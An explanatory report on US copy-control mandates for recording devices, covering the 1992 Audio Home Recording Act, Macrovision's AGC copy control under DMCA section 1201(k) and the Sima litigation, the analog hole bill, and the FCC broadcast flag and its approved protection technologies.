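The court did not decide the claims about General Motors systems that used flash memory, which were still before the trial court. Edwards agreed with the Ninth Circuit that an ordinary hard drive is not a digital musical recording, but took no position on whether the Rio was exempt.

Under the ruling, the Act might well cover a car stereo whose drive held only songs and the software to play them. The manufacturer could avoid the copy limit and the royalty by adding a road map to the drive.

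### Whether Congress made a mistake

There is strong evidence that Congress left computers out on purpose. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported that Senator DeConcini, the bill's sponsor, had worried that "phonorecord" might cover technology nobody intended to regulate. After consultation with computer and telecommunications companies, the committee replaced the term with "audiogram", which became "digital musical recording" in the final Act. In a passage that both courts quoted, the committee explained that a personal computer's recording function is mainly for data and programs. The committee also knew that some exempt machines would be able to copy music.

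It is less clear that the computer industry was bargaining over music. The committee quoted a November 1991 letter in which the industry's trade group, the Computer and Business Equipment Manufacturers Association, complained that the definition was too broad and that the bill did not make clear that people may not copy computer programs. The bill protected home copying from lawsuits, so a loose definition might have protected people who copied software that happened to make sounds. Software companies had good reason to want programs excluded, but that reason had little to do with SCMS.

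The claim that computer makers refused to accept SCMS comes from later and less neutral sources. In the Rio case, Diamond supplied a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations, who described the exclusion of computers as part of a compromise without which the computer industry would have vigorously opposed the Act. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2019) gave a fuller account in a brief that it and six other groups filed in support of the carmakers. According to the brief, manufacturers feared that checking every stream of data for a marking would slow their machines, and they did not want the Secretary of Commerce, who could certify new copy controls, to design their products. Both accounts are consistent with the committee's report, but they come from parties that wanted a narrow reading of the Act.

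Congress therefore excluded computers deliberately, but it probably did not foresee how much the exclusion would matter. The committee's examples of objects that hold music were discs, tapes and records, and it hoped the new term would spare Congress from returning to the subject "almost annually". The committee had no reason to consider a pocket player that took all its music from a computer. Edwards thought the same debate would probably have gone differently in 2002.

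### General-purpose computers and the Hollings bill

A digital tape recorder receives one kind of signal, and the copy-control markings are always in the same place. A computer receives emails, spreadsheets and songs in many formats, and the meaning of the data depends on the program that opens it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that a computer with SCMS would have to search all incoming data for markings. It could not do this with encrypted data, such as a bank payment, unless someone disabled or defeated the encryption.

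The association had an interest in making the task sound hard. Congress could have written a narrower rule that applied only to music software, but computer owners can install a different program, and a program that ignores the marking is no harder to write than one that obeys it. To make the rule effective, Congress would have had to regulate everyone who writes music software or control which programs a computer can run.

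In March 2002, Senator Ernest Hollings, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, accepted the first of these consequences in a bill he introduced, the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act. It would have banned the sale of any "digital media device" without approved copy protection. The term covered hardware and software that reproduced copyrighted works in digital form, played or displayed them, or retrieved them for another device. Personal computers, televisions, portable players and even media player software written and sold by a student would have needed the protection.

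The bill would have given manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups a year to agree on a technical standard. If they failed, the FCC would have written one. The bill also called for encoding rules that took account of fair use and let households make personal copies of ordinary television programmes.

Disney and News Corporation, the bill's most prominent supporters, argued that studios would not release valuable films in digital form without protection, and that the shortage of such material was holding back broadband and digital television. Intel and other technology companies opposed the bill, as did consumer and civil liberties groups. They objected that a government standard would freeze the design of products that changed every few months and make computers less useful for everything else.

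The bill never came to a vote. Senator Patrick Leahy opposed it, and he chaired the Judiciary Committee, which is responsible for copyright. The 1992 Act passed after the music and electronics industries agreed on its terms, and its definitions kept the computer industry from objecting. Hollings had no such agreement, and his definition gave nearly every computer or software company a reason to fight the bill.

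### What the Act still collects

The Copyright Office's web page *DART* (digital audio recording technology) still lists the forms and payments that the 1992 Act requires, but the payments have almost stopped. The table shows royalties received in each fiscal year, with those for recorders and blank media rounded to the nearest thousand dollars. For comparison, it includes royalties from cable and satellite companies, which pay to retransmit broadcasts under other parts of copyright law. Figures for the first two years come from the Library of Congress' *Statutory Licensing Fiduciary Assets* for fiscal 2022, and the rest come from the 2024 edition (Library of Congress, 2025).

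| Fiscal year | Digital audio recorders and blank media | Cable and satellite |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $0 | $222.6 million |
| 2022 | $4,000 | $215.6 million |
| 2023 | $0 | $211.6 million |
| 2024 | $0 | $194.1 million |

If the whole $4,000 was for recorders, it covered between 500 and 4,000 machines at the Act's original maximum of $8 and minimum of $1 each. The money was a late payment for the 2019 filing year. In September 2024, the Library held $155,000 in undistributed audio royalties. More than half was from the 2014 filing year, and none was from after 2017.

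Royalties are an imperfect measure of what the Act covers, because a company that considers its product exempt pays nothing unless someone sues. The carmakers were in that position until 2020. But the Alliance had a strong incentive to look for covered devices, and it spent years in court over car stereos. If recorders that clearly met the definition had had a large market, the Alliance would probably have pursued them first.

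### Narrow definitions and useful products

Many copyright scholars regard the Act as a failure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association quotes David Nimmer, co-author of a leading copyright treatise, describing it as "the worst thing that had ever happened to the Copyright Act". He objected that Congress had designed the law around digital tape, which never became popular, and had left out the computers that people later used to copy music. By the time of the Rio ruling, less than seven years after the Act passed, a listener could avoid SCMS completely by using a computer and a portable player.

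The narrow definition is easiest to defend for computers. A computer that obeyed SCMS could have blocked legitimate copies, such as those allowed by fair use. Such an error in a tape recorder affects only music, but in a computer it could interfere with work unrelated to music.

The case is weaker for portable players. Diamond told the Ninth Circuit that it had already added SCMS to the computer software that loaded songs onto the Rio, which suggests the requirement was not very burdensome. Diamond could perhaps have paid the small royalty and still sold the Rio, and musicians would have earned something from each one. Uncertainty was the greater danger for a company with a new product, because a wrong guess about the definition could mean damages for every device it sold.

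Consumers also lack protection when a device falls outside the Act, because section 1008, which bars lawsuits over home copying, depends on the same definitions. In 2001, the Ninth Circuit held in a case against the file-sharing service Napster that the Act does not cover downloading MP3 files to a computer. The Digital Justice Foundation, which supported the Alliance in the car stereo case, argued that a broader reading would give consumers more protection for a few dollars per device. The industry association replied that fair use already allows most private copying, and that the foundation had ignored the drawbacks of the copy limit. The reply is persuasive about the copy limit, but fair use protects consumers less than section 1008 does, because it is a defence that someone may have to argue in court.

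A broader definition might not have lasted either. Many European countries charge levies on copying equipment, and these have led to long disputes over whether computers should be covered. Finland replaced its levy with a government fund in 2014, after its parliament concluded that the list of products subject to the levy was too closely tied to particular technologies.

Congress might have done better to define the devices that owe royalties separately from those that must limit copying. A royalty does not change how a machine works, so Congress could have applied it to a list of products that an agency updated as people's habits changed. A copy limit such as SCMS has to operate inside the machine, which is a good reason to confine it to simple recorders. Congress used one definition for both, so keeping SCMS out of computers also meant giving up royalties on many of the devices that replaced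 tape.

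## The Macrovision requirement for video recorders

Congress passed its second recorder mandate in October 1998, as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Digital audio recorders were rare when Congress regulated them in 1992, but by 1998 most American homes had an analogue video recorder. Because of a quirk in their circuits, many of these machines already made unwatchable copies of protected films. The mandate required manufacturers to keep that quirk or build in something with the same effect.

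### How AGC copy control works

An analogue television draws its picture as a series of horizontal lines, from the top of the screen to the bottom. The signal is a varying voltage, and a higher voltage makes a brighter spot. Before each line, the voltage dips below the level for black. This dip, the sync pulse, triggers the start of the new line. After the last line, the beam that draws the picture needs time to return to the top, so the signal includes a group of lines with no picture, called the vertical blanking interval.

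On the usual American scale, the blanking level (close to black) is 0, peak white is 100 and the bottom of a sync pulse is −40.

Signals reach a recorder at different strengths, so its automatic gain control (AGC) circuit strengthens or weakens them before they go onto the tape. The circuit measures a signal's strength from the sync pulse, which should always be 40 units deep, because in the picture a dark scene would look the same as a weak signal. If the pulse measures only 20 units, the circuit doubles the signal.

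*Method and apparatus for processing a video signal*, a patent that Ryan assigned to Macrovision, describes how to make this circuit choose the wrong gain. The method adds pairs of pulses to the vertical blanking interval. The first pulse in each pair dips to −40, and the recorder cannot distinguish it from a genuine sync pulse. The second immediately rises to peak white or above.

The circuit measures a sync pulse from its bottom to the level just after it. After a genuine pulse that level is 0, so the circuit measures 40 units. After one of Ryan's false pulses the level is 100, so it measures 140. The signal therefore seems 140 ÷ 40 = 3.5 times too strong, and the circuit cuts it to 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 29%. Peak white goes onto the tape at 29 units instead of 100, and the genuine sync pulses shrink from 40 units to about 11. The copy's picture is dim, and it is unstable because the television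 has trouble detecting where each line starts.

Ryan gave nearly the same figures, 350% and 30%, for an earlier version of the invention. For the strongest effect, he recommended raising the white pulse as high as the equipment allowed, usually between 100% and 125% of peak white. At 125%, the circuit would measure 165 units and cut the signal to 24%. His experiments suggested that the false sync pulse should last at least one microsecond and the white pulse at least three. One of his examples has seven pairs of pulses in a single line, which lasts about 64 microseconds.

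A television still shows the original normally because the pulses are in the vertical blanking interval. Ryan's earlier version put white pulses just after the genuine sync pulses, where a television sets its black level. This could darken the picture, so he had added them to only some of the lines, such as every third one. Moving them solved this problem. Some televisions would have displayed the pulses while the beam returned to the top of the screen, so he also suggested adding a few blank lines above and below the picture and putting the pulses there. Most sets would hide these lines because they cut off the edges of the picture.

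Macrovision's other method, colorstripe, spoils the colour of copies. Each line of the signal begins with a colour burst, a short reference wave the television uses to work out the colours that follow. Colorstripe alters the timing of this wave on some lines. The original looks normal on a television, but a copy has bands of wrong colour. *Method and Apparatus for Defeating Effects of Color Burst Modifications*, a later patent, describes this effect.

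SCMS, the copy limit in digital audio recorders, works only in machines with a circuit to detect it, whereas AGC copy control worked on ordinary video recorders with no special circuit. But manufacturers could easily change the gain circuit so that the pulses had no effect, and many recorders were unaffected by them before the mandate, as Band (2006) wrote in *Brief Amici Curiae of Computer & Communications Industry Association*, on behalf of technology companies, libraries and consumer groups. Macrovision's licences required recorders to respond to the pulses, but bound only the companies that signed them.

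### The recorders that section 1201(k) covers

In September 1986 Jack Valenti, the president of the film studios' trade association, urged a Senate panel to require video recorders to include a device that would stop people from copying films from one machine to another. He put the cost at less than 15 cents a recorder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *VCR Anti-Copying Device Urged* (1986). Twelve years later the studios and the electronics manufacturers agreed on terms. Senator Orrin Hatch, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee, said in the Congressional Record (1998) that their agreement was the basis for section 1201(k).

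The section, in the U.S. Code's *Circumvention of copyright protection systems* (2011), covers machines that record analogue video on magnetic tape. Congress gave manufacturers 18 months to comply, until 28 April 2000, and longer for the rarer formats.

| Type of analogue recorder | When AGC copy control became compulsory |
|---|---|
| VHS recorder | 28 April 2000 |
| 8mm camcorder | 28 April 2000 |
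| Beta recorder | After that date, once Americans bought 1,000 in a calendar year |
| 8mm recorder other than a camcorder | After that date, once Americans bought 20,000 in a calendar year |
| Any other recorder with an input for the American NTSC signal | 28 April 2000 |

The rule in the last row prevented companies from avoiding the law by inventing a new kind of tape. The thresholds spared manufacturers the cost of redesigning machines that sold in small numbers, but they applied to the whole industry's sales. If three companies each sold 400 Beta recorders in a year, the total would be 1,200 and all three would have to comply, though none could have known this from its own sales.

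The 18 months could also have given manufacturers time to sell recorders that ignored the pulses. Congress therefore banned them, effective immediately, from redesigning any VHS or 8mm model that already responded to AGC copy control so that it no longer did.

Congress treated colorstripe more leniently. Companies could not remove the response to colorstripe from VHS models that had it. Established manufacturers whose models had never responded did not have to add the response, but a company making its first VHS recorder had to include it. The rule thus preserved the existing market but held newcomers to a standard that some of their competitors did not have to meet.

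The mandate exempts professional machines, second-hand machines, and anything a camcorder records through its own lens. Without the last exemption, camcorders might have had to check home videos for copy control.

Selling a non-compliant recorder counts as selling a circumvention tool, with the same damages and criminal penalties. The section requires "automatic gain control copy control technology" and gives the term the meaning that the electronics and film industries commonly gave it in October 1998, rather than defining the technology itself. Manufacturers already knew what that technology was, and the fixed date protected them from later changes to the method.

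### Which programmes may carry the copy control

A television network could have stopped all home taping by adding Ryan's pulses to its broadcasts. Congress prevented this with encoding rules for both AGC copy control and colorstripe.

| Type of programme | May the copy control block a first recording? | May it block a copy of that recording? |
|---|---|---|
| Prerecorded tape or disc | Yes | Yes |
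| Pay-per-view or on-demand programme with its own fee | Yes | Yes |
| Channel or service that viewers pay for by subscription | No | Yes |
| Free broadcast | No | No |

The rules roughly follow what the viewer has paid for. Someone who rents a film or orders a boxing match buys a single viewing, whereas a subscriber to a film channel pays for everything on it and may want to watch some of it later. Senator John Ashcroft noted in the Senate debate (Congressional Record, *Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, 1998) that the limits left room for the home taping the Supreme Court had accepted in *Sony*.

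The rule for subscription channels was hard to use with the technology that Congress required. Suppose Maya tapes a film from a subscription channel and Tom wants to copy her tape. The channel may block Tom's copy but not Maya's, yet adding the pulses to the broadcast spoils her tape too. Blocking only Tom's copy requires Maya's recorder to make a clean recording and add the pulses when she plays it. A digital recorder could do this but an ordinary VHS machine could not, so with VHS machines the channel could comply only by leaving both copies unrestricted.

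A broadcaster that breaks the encoding rules commits an "act of circumvention", for which a court can award $200 to $2,500 in damages. It is unclear whether a network that copy-protected a free broadcast of a football match would commit one act or one for each viewer who tried to tape it. If it is one act, $2,500 is trivial for a network. An injured viewer could also ask a court to order the network to stop, but few people would go to court over a spoiled tape. Manufacturers or consumer groups would probably have to enforce the rules.

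### The clause against design mandates

Despite an apparent conflict, the mandate is compatible with section 1201(c)(3) of the same Act, under which manufacturers need not make their products respond to any particular protection measure. That exemption applies only if the product does not otherwise fall within the Act's bans on circumvention tools. Under section 1201(k), a recorder that does not conform falls within one of those bans, so its manufacturer cannot ignore AGC copy control.

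Ashcroft had written the clause to protect engineers from lawsuits over their designs. Before Congress added the recorder mandate, critics thought the condition made the clause circular, because it could mean that manufacturers need not respond to a measure as long as they responded to it. A House committee deleted the condition, but it returned in the final text. Ashcroft told the Senate that the condition now made sense, because manufacturers had no general duty to respond but did have "a single, very limited, and carefully defined mandate" for analogue recorders.

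Other members of Congress wanted to keep the mandate limited. Senator Patrick Leahy pointed out that neither chamber's original bill had contained it, and both he and Hatch said that it should not become a precedent for dictating standards to the computer software industry. In the House debate, published in the Congressional Record as *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), Representative Tom Bliley assured members that makers of popular consumer electronics would face no design mandate. He was wrong about video recorders, which were very popular and were covered by the mandate.

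Despite these assurances, Senator Ernest Hollings cited the Macrovision requirement at a 2002 U.S. Senate hearing as an earlier example of what he wanted for digital television and broadband. He acknowledged that industry had agreed on the technology first, which was not true of his own bill.

### Macrovision's patents and promises

Macrovision held patents on both methods that Congress required, though the section never mentions the company. Every maker of VHS recorders might therefore have needed Macrovision's permission to obey the law, and could not threaten to use a competitor's technology instead. Macrovision's president, William Krepick, acknowledged this "unique position" in an October 1998 letter to Hatch, who placed it in the Congressional Record.

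Krepick promised to license the technology on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, a phrase that standards bodies use for patents that everyone must be able to license. Manufacturers of the consumer recorders covered by the mandate would pay no royalties for using it with prerecorded films. Makers of other devices that responded to the copy control on such films, or generated it, would pay modest fees. Royalties could still apply to set-top boxes.

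He also promised not to change the methods without agreement across the industries involved. Macrovision would drop an earlier contract term that had made manufacturers of televisions and other displays responsible for ensuring that their products showed protected films properly. It would also take part in a forum where film, electronics and computer companies could resolve such problems.

Free licences for recorders probably cost Macrovision little. Its customers included film studios, and its copy control was worth more to a studio if every new recorder responded to it. Macrovision could also earn income from DVD players, because the encryption systems then in use for DVDs already required players to add its pulses to their analogue outputs. Krepick wrote that the company would not have made these promises without the legislation. Macrovision presented the Act as congressional recognition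 of its technology as an industry standard in an announcement that DVD Review reposted as *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard* (1998).

Congress had a practical reason to choose AGC copy control, since studios had already released films with it and many recorders already responded to it. A new marking, however neutral, would not have protected those films and would have required new circuits in every recorder. The arrangement's weakness is that the promises are in a letter. Section 1201(k) sets no licence terms or royalty limit, so a manufacturer that considered Macrovision's terms unreasonable would have had to persuade a court to enforce the letter. Congress could have made the mandate conditional on free licences, at no apparent cost to the studios.

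### Digital converters and *Macrovision v. Sima*

The requirement remains in the U.S. Code, although Funai, the last known manufacturer of VHS recorders, stopped making them in 2016. It began to lose its practical value well before then, because people could copy films with digital equipment. DVD recorders, hard-disk recorders and computers do not record in analogue form on tape, so their makers have no duty under section 1201(k).

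These devices also defeat AGC copy control without any special circuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explains that digital displays have no beam to return to the top of the screen, so digital video converters ignore the vertical blanking interval and drop Ryan's pulses.

Sima Products sold boxes under the names "CopyThis!" and "GoDVD" that used this effect. A customer connected one between a DVD player and a recorder. The box converted the player's analogue output to digital form, which removed the pulses, and could then convert it back into a clean analogue signal. Macrovision sued in June 2005, claiming that the boxes infringed its patents and were illegal circumvention tools. The company owned patents on its copy control and on ways of defeating it.

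Judge Richard Owen temporarily banned sales of the boxes in April 2006, before any trial (Owen, 2006, *Macrovision v. Sima Products Corp*). Sima argued that customers used the boxes to make backup copies and to transfer home videos. Owen replied that fair use was no defence for a company that sells circumvention tools, and that he knew of no authority that treated backup copies as fair use. Sima had advertised on its website that the boxes could get round copy protection. It could have used a different chip, licensed by Macrovision, that recognised the copy control. Sima had not argued that this chip would impair the boxes' other functions.

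Judge Owen had relied on the wrong part of the Act, the ban on tools that give people access to protected works. AGC copy control does not restrict access, since anyone with a DVD player and a television can watch the film. In a second ruling that May, he accepted this correction but kept the ban on sales in place under the neighbouring provision, which covers measures that restrict copying. He asked why Sima would need to make its devices if the copy control were not effective.

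Band's brief supported Sima's appeal. Relying on section 1201(c)(3), it argued that a digital device that drops the pulses is failing to respond to a signal, and that manufacturers are generally free to make devices that don't respond. If failing to respond were circumvention, a company would have to make its devices respond to every marking any publisher invented. The brief added that the United States had put the same principle into six trade agreements and a proposed seventh. It also compared AGC copy control to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front door, and argued that someone who walks in the front has not picked the lock.

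Macrovision answered that the Act does not distinguish between "active" measures and "passive" ones that need a device to respond. The argument from section 1201(c)(3) is still persuasive for an ordinary digital recorder, whose maker has no use for the blanking interval, but it is less persuasive for Sima, because the clause does not protect a product marketed for circumvention. Owen could have based his decision on the advertising alone. By also relying on the licensed chip, he came close to requiring a digital product to respond to AGC copy control, although Hatch and Leahy had both told the Senate that the recorder mandate did not apply to digital technology.

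A ban on sales before trial is also weak authority because it depends on what the judge thinks a trial is likely to show. The patent dispute was still going on in October 2006, when Owen heard arguments about what the patents meant, according to his ruling in *Macrovision Corporation v. Sima Products Corporation* (2006).

### The analog hole bill

Studios called the wider problem the "analog hole". A film could be encrypted until it reached the disc player, but the player sent it to older televisions as an ordinary analogue signal, which a digital device could record. Macrovision's methods gave some protection to standard-definition signals, but nothing comparable existed for high definition, according to Stereophile's *Closing the Analog Hole*.

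In December 2005, Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced H.R. 4569, the *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005*, in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have covered consumer hardware designed to take in an analogue video signal and record it or convert it to digital form. This included computers with a video input, and the bill also covered the software that ran the input. Devices that could only display programmes would have been exempt.

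Covered devices would have had to look for two markings. CGMS-A is a short code that indicates whether people may copy a programme. VEIL is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the video, and would have served mainly as a check on CGMS-A. If a device found VEIL but no CGMS-A code, it would have had to treat the code as removed and the programme as one that nobody may copy. To avoid this restriction, a person who removed the code would have had to remove the watermark too.

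The bill banned lasting copies of the most restricted programmes but let a device store each part for up to 90 minutes, so that viewers could pause. Suppose Maya orders a film that starts at 8:00, pauses it at 8:10 and returns at 9:45. By then her recorder has had to delete everything it recorded before 8:15, so she misses five minutes of the film. If a programme allowed one generation of copies, she could keep a recording, but only on the machine that made it or in another approved form.

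The encoding rules resembled those of 1998. Broadcasters still could not limit how many copies people made of free programmes, but they could now stop those copies from leaving the home, except to places such as the owner's car or second residence.

Sensenbrenner and Conyers also tried to close gaps in the earlier law. A recorder that ordinary consumers commonly bought would not have counted as professional, whatever its maker called it. The Patent and Trademark Office would have written robustness rules strict enough that people could not defeat the controls with generally available tools, and would have difficulty doing so even with professional ones. The office could also have approved improvements to VEIL if it stopped working, but switching to a better watermark from another company would have required a new law.

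Manufacturers would have had only 12 months from enactment, and the office could take about four of those to write the detailed rules. Yet the bill described 18 months as the generally accepted manufacturing cycle for substantial changes to the detectors.

Another problem with VEIL was that its technical specification was not openly available, as a blogger at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy found when he asked the company that sold it for a copy (Princeton CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law*, 2006). Congress had not defined AGC copy control in 1998 either, but anyone could read Ryan's patent and most manufacturers already knew the method. With VEIL, engineers and the public could not easily have found out what the law required or checked whether the watermark worked.

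The television company HBO backed the bill because only some manufacturers obeyed CGMS-A voluntarily. Its executive Bob Zitter wanted a "level playing field", according to Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'*. The House sent the bill to a subcommittee, and it never became law.

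## How the broadcast flag was meant to work

Two years before the analog hole bill, the FCC adopted its own mandate for digital television. American stations broadcast their free programmes unencrypted, so a digital receiver could turn the signal into a near-perfect file that a computer could send to others. The film studios' trade group, the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), wanted receivers that would prevent this. Studios and broadcasters warned that they would otherwise move their most valuable programmes to pay services, which could protect them.

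The warning worried the FCC because Congress had told it to manage the switch from analogue to digital broadcasting, and viewers had little reason to buy a digital television without good programmes to watch. The media company Viacom argued that a programme has to earn back its cost through several sales. If someone put a free copy of the first broadcast on the internet, later sales to foreign broadcasters and other outlets could suffer.

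Opponents replied that the files were too big to share. One of them estimated that it could take four days to upload an hour of high-definition television over an ordinary home connection. The EFF said that the programmes already on the internet came from analogue broadcasts and cable. But the MPAA predicted that, if trends continued, people would be able to download a high-definition film within a few years in less time than it took to watch. The FCC accepted that the threat was not imminent, but decided to act before many more people owned unprotected receivers.

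### The discussion group and the 2003 order

Between November 2001 and June 2002, more than 80 representatives of the film, broadcasting, cable, electronics and computer industries worked on a design in the Broadcast Protection Discussion Subgroup. They agreed on the marking but not on who should approve the technologies that would protect a programme after it left the receiver, how far a home network extended, or how hard the controls should be to defeat.

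The MPAA then sent the FCC draft rules that it had written with Hitachi, Intel, Matsushita, Sony and Toshiba. These five companies had developed an encryption system called Digital Transmission Content Protection (DTCP). The FCC used the draft as a starting point for its order of 4 November 2003, but rejected the parts on robustness and approvals. Commissioners Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein dissented from parts of the order. Manufacturers had until 1 July 2005 to comply, but a court struck the rules down before then.

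The FCC also considered requiring stations to encrypt their broadcasts, which Motorola and some other technology companies preferred. Encryption protects a programme from the moment it leaves the transmitter, whereas the flag protects it only in receivers that respond to the flag. But households that already had digital receivers would have needed new equipment, and choosing an encryption method might have taken years. The flag let existing sets keep working, which the FCC considered more important than the better security of encryption. Some stations now encrypt broadcasts in a newer television standard.

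### A programme's path through the system

The flag is a short series of bits called the redistribution control descriptor. A station that wanted to protect a film could add the flag to the data tables sent with the picture and sound, but no station had to use it. The technical standard left room for extra instructions after the flag, but the FCC forbade stations to send any, so no one could later turn the flag into a limit on copying without the agency's permission.

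In the receiver, a demodulator turns the radio signal into a stream of data, and a processor then checks the tables for the flag. The mandate covered products with a demodulator for digital television, including computers with a television tuner. It did not cover DVD players, digital video recorders or computers sold without a tuner, as the FCC emphasised in a statement reported in TV Technology's *FCC Adopts Anti-Piracy Protection For DTV* (2003).

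A manufacturer might have tried to avoid the rules by building a receiver that never checked for the flag. The FCC therefore restricted "unscreened" programmes (those the receiver had not yet checked) in almost the same way as flagged ones. A receiver could release a programme freely only after checking it and finding no flag.

The table shows what a receiver could do with a marked programme under the FCC rules.

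| Destination | Condition |
|---|---|
| Analogue output | None |
| Digital output | Uses an approved protection technology |
| Output that recreates a broadcast or cable signal | Keeps the flag in the signal |
| Another product | The receiver alone controls access, for example through encryption |
| Unprotected DVI video output on a computer | At most 350,000 pixels per frame and 30 frames per second |
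| Digital recording | Plays only through the device that made it, or uses an approved recording method |

The DVI exception was for people with older computer screens. A 720 by 480 picture has 345,600 pixels, just within the limit. A high-definition picture of 1920 by 1080 has six times as many, so the computer would have had to reduce the picture's resolution.

Suppose Maya's new television receives a marked film, and she wants to save it on a recorder that has no tuner. The FCC's rules don't cover the recorder, but they let the television send the film through its digital output only with an approved technology. If that technology is DTCP, the two machines first exchange keys to confirm that both are licensed products. The television then encrypts the film, and the recorder decrypts it. To get its keys, the recorder's manufacturer signed a licence that requires the recorder to protect the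 film as well. The FCC could therefore regulate only the receiver and rely on contracts to control the devices connected to it.

DTCP's licensing body could also disable a device, for instance if someone had copied its keys, by adding it to a list sent out with new programmes and new products. Any DTCP device that received the list would stop exchanging programmes with the listed device.

The FCC closed two other gaps. Companies that made demodulator chips could sell them only inside compliant products or to buyers who had promised in writing to follow the same rule. Buyers had to file these promises with the FCC, which would make them public. Cable and satellite companies that carried a flagged broadcast had to keep the flag or give the programme equivalent protection, and they could not restrict a broadcast that the station had not flagged.

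The MPAA also asked for a rule on equipment that creates television signals. It feared that people would add a false flag to a film from a DVD or a premium channel. The flag allowed unlimited copying within the system, so a false one could have replaced a stricter control and made the film easier to copy. The FCC declined because its concern was free television, and this rule would have protected other kinds of programme.

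### What owners could still do

Under the broadcast flag, viewers could record any broadcast, keep the recording and make as many copies as they liked. The flag limited where copies could go, whereas the Serial Copy Management System (SCMS) had limited copies of copies. The FCC changed the name of its proceeding from "copy protection" to "content protection" to make this clear.

With an approved recording method, Maya could burn the film onto a disc and lend it to Tom, who could watch it on a compatible player. She could not attach the film to an email or put it on a file-sharing network, but the FCC allowed her to send it online if an approved technology kept it from spreading indiscriminately.

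Maya's older equipment would keep working, with one exception that the FCC acknowledged. If she recorded a disc on a new machine, it would not play on a DVD player she already owned. The agency called this a "single, narrow example" and thought the benefits outweighed it.

### How hard the controls had to be to defeat

The MPAA and its partners wanted controls that could withstand attacks by experts. Their draft covered how the receiver was built, the paths data took inside it, and what a manufacturer had to do if someone later found a way around the protection. A group of computer and software companies proposed that manufacturers plan for attacks by ordinary users instead. The FCC agreed and replaced the draft with the short "ordinary user" test.

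Under a note to the rule, a receiver had to withstand screwdrivers, jumpers (small connectors that join two points on a circuit), clips and soldering irons. It also had to withstand specialised tools that were widely available at a reasonable price, such as devices that rewrite the program stored on a chip and software for analysing other software. The note excluded tools designed and supplied specifically to defeat the protection.

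The list looks demanding because few households own a chip programmer, and the test also depends on the person's skill. If an engineer found a way to disable the check and published simple instructions, and Maya followed them with a soldering iron, it is unclear whether the manufacturer would have met the test. If the engineer instead sold her a gadget made to disable the check, the exclusion would protect the manufacturer.

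The FCC defended the lower standard with the MPAA's own argument that a person who hacks a device disables only that device. It called the standard a minimum and offered to consider complaints about weak products. Many manufacturers would have had to do more, because the licences for DTCP and several similar technologies had their own detailed robustness rules.

### The thirteen approved technologies

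A receiver needed an approved technology to send a marked programme in full quality through an ordinary digital output. Under the MPAA's proposal, a technology could join the approved list if three major studios or broadcasting groups, including at least two studios, used or approved it. Two studios would be enough if ten major manufacturers had also licensed it. A technology could also qualify by being at least as effective as a listed technology, or by appearing in a listed technology's licence terms.

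The FCC did not want one industry to have so much control over the products of others, so it created an interim process. A developer submitted its technology to the agency, anyone could object within 20 days, and the developer had 10 days to reply. The FCC expected to decide within a further 90 days. It could consider the technology's security, how far it let viewers redistribute programmes, its licence terms and its effect on viewers. If someone broke an approved technology, anyone could ask the agency to withdraw the approval.

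Developers submitted thirteen technologies, and the FCC approved all of them in August 2004, with some conditions. The table describes eight, using details from the FCC's *Digital Output Protection Technology and Recording Method Certifications* (2004). The other five were Philips and Hewlett-Packard's system for recordable DVDs and four versions of Sony's MagicGate, which protected recordings on small discs and memory cards.

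| Technology | Purpose | Main limits on a marked programme |
|---|---|---|
| DTCP | Encrypts the link between devices | 34 devices per source, with distance limits on home networks |
| HDCP | Encrypts the link to a screen | No copying |
| TiVoGuard | Shares recordings among TiVo devices | Normally 10 devices on one account |
| CPRM | Encrypts recordings on discs and memory cards | Plays only on CPRM devices |
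| D-VHS | Records digital video on tape | Restricts further copies |
| Windows Media DRM | Protects files on computers and other devices | 10 devices for streaming, with distance limits on home networks |
| Helix | Protects files on computers and other devices | 10 devices in six months, with distance limits |
| SmartRight | Links a household's devices with smart cards | 10 screens, with distance limits at first |

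The distance limits combined two checks. The first was a counter in each packet of data, which let the packet pass through no more than three routers. The FCC considered this too weak on its own, because a virtual private network can wrap the packet inside another one so that the counter does not fall on the way. The second check required a message and its reply to travel between two devices within 7 milliseconds. Light covers about 2,100 kilometres in that time, so in theory a device more than 1,000 kilometres away could reply soon enough. Real networks are much slower, so the check would have ruled out many distant devices, but it could not prove that two devices were in the same house.

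Two of the approvals conflicted with the FCC's promise that people could copy what they recorded. The agency accepted HDCP because it only carried the picture to a screen and because other technologies allowed copying. It accepted D-VHS on condition that owners could link two machines to make more copies. It said that copy limits would count strongly against a technology in future cases.

The FCC expected DTCP to be the main choice at first, because it was the only output technology open to all manufacturers that allowed copying. To get a licence, a company had to agree not to enforce any of its patents that DTCP needed. Philips and Hewlett-Packard objected to similar terms, which they thought would make them give up valuable rights. DTCP's licensing body answered that the arrangement kept fees low. The FCC found no evidence of anticompetitive conduct, but Martin (2004), in *Statement of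 Commissioner Kevin J. Martin*, warned that the clause "could hinder competition and suppress innovation".

Macrovision was in a similar position in 1998, when manufacturers had only its letter to rely on. The FCC gave manufacturers somewhat more protection by examining the licence terms before approving a technology, requiring developers to report important changes, and reserving the right to reconsider an approval on antitrust grounds.

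### The dispute over TiVo

TiVo sold recorders that stored programmes on a hard disk. Its TiVoGuard system let a customer share recordings among devices on one account, paid for by credit card. Each device had to renew a certificate regularly with TiVo's servers to keep sending programmes to the others. A planned feature, TiVoToGo, would also send recordings over the internet to the customer's computer, such as a laptop in a hotel, which would play them only with a registered hardware key plugged in.

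The MPAA objected that the customer's devices could be anywhere. It wanted programmes to stay in and around the home until the industry and the FCC had settled the technical and legal questions about remote access. Microsoft, RealNetworks (the company behind Helix) and DTCP's licensing body agreed to distance limits, and Thomson, which developed SmartRight, agreed for the time being, but TiVo refused. According to TV Technology's *TiVo wins FCC OK for users to share programs*, broadcasters and the National Football League also protested, partly because people might watch regional games outside their area. TiVo replied that its system could not relay a three-hour game live.

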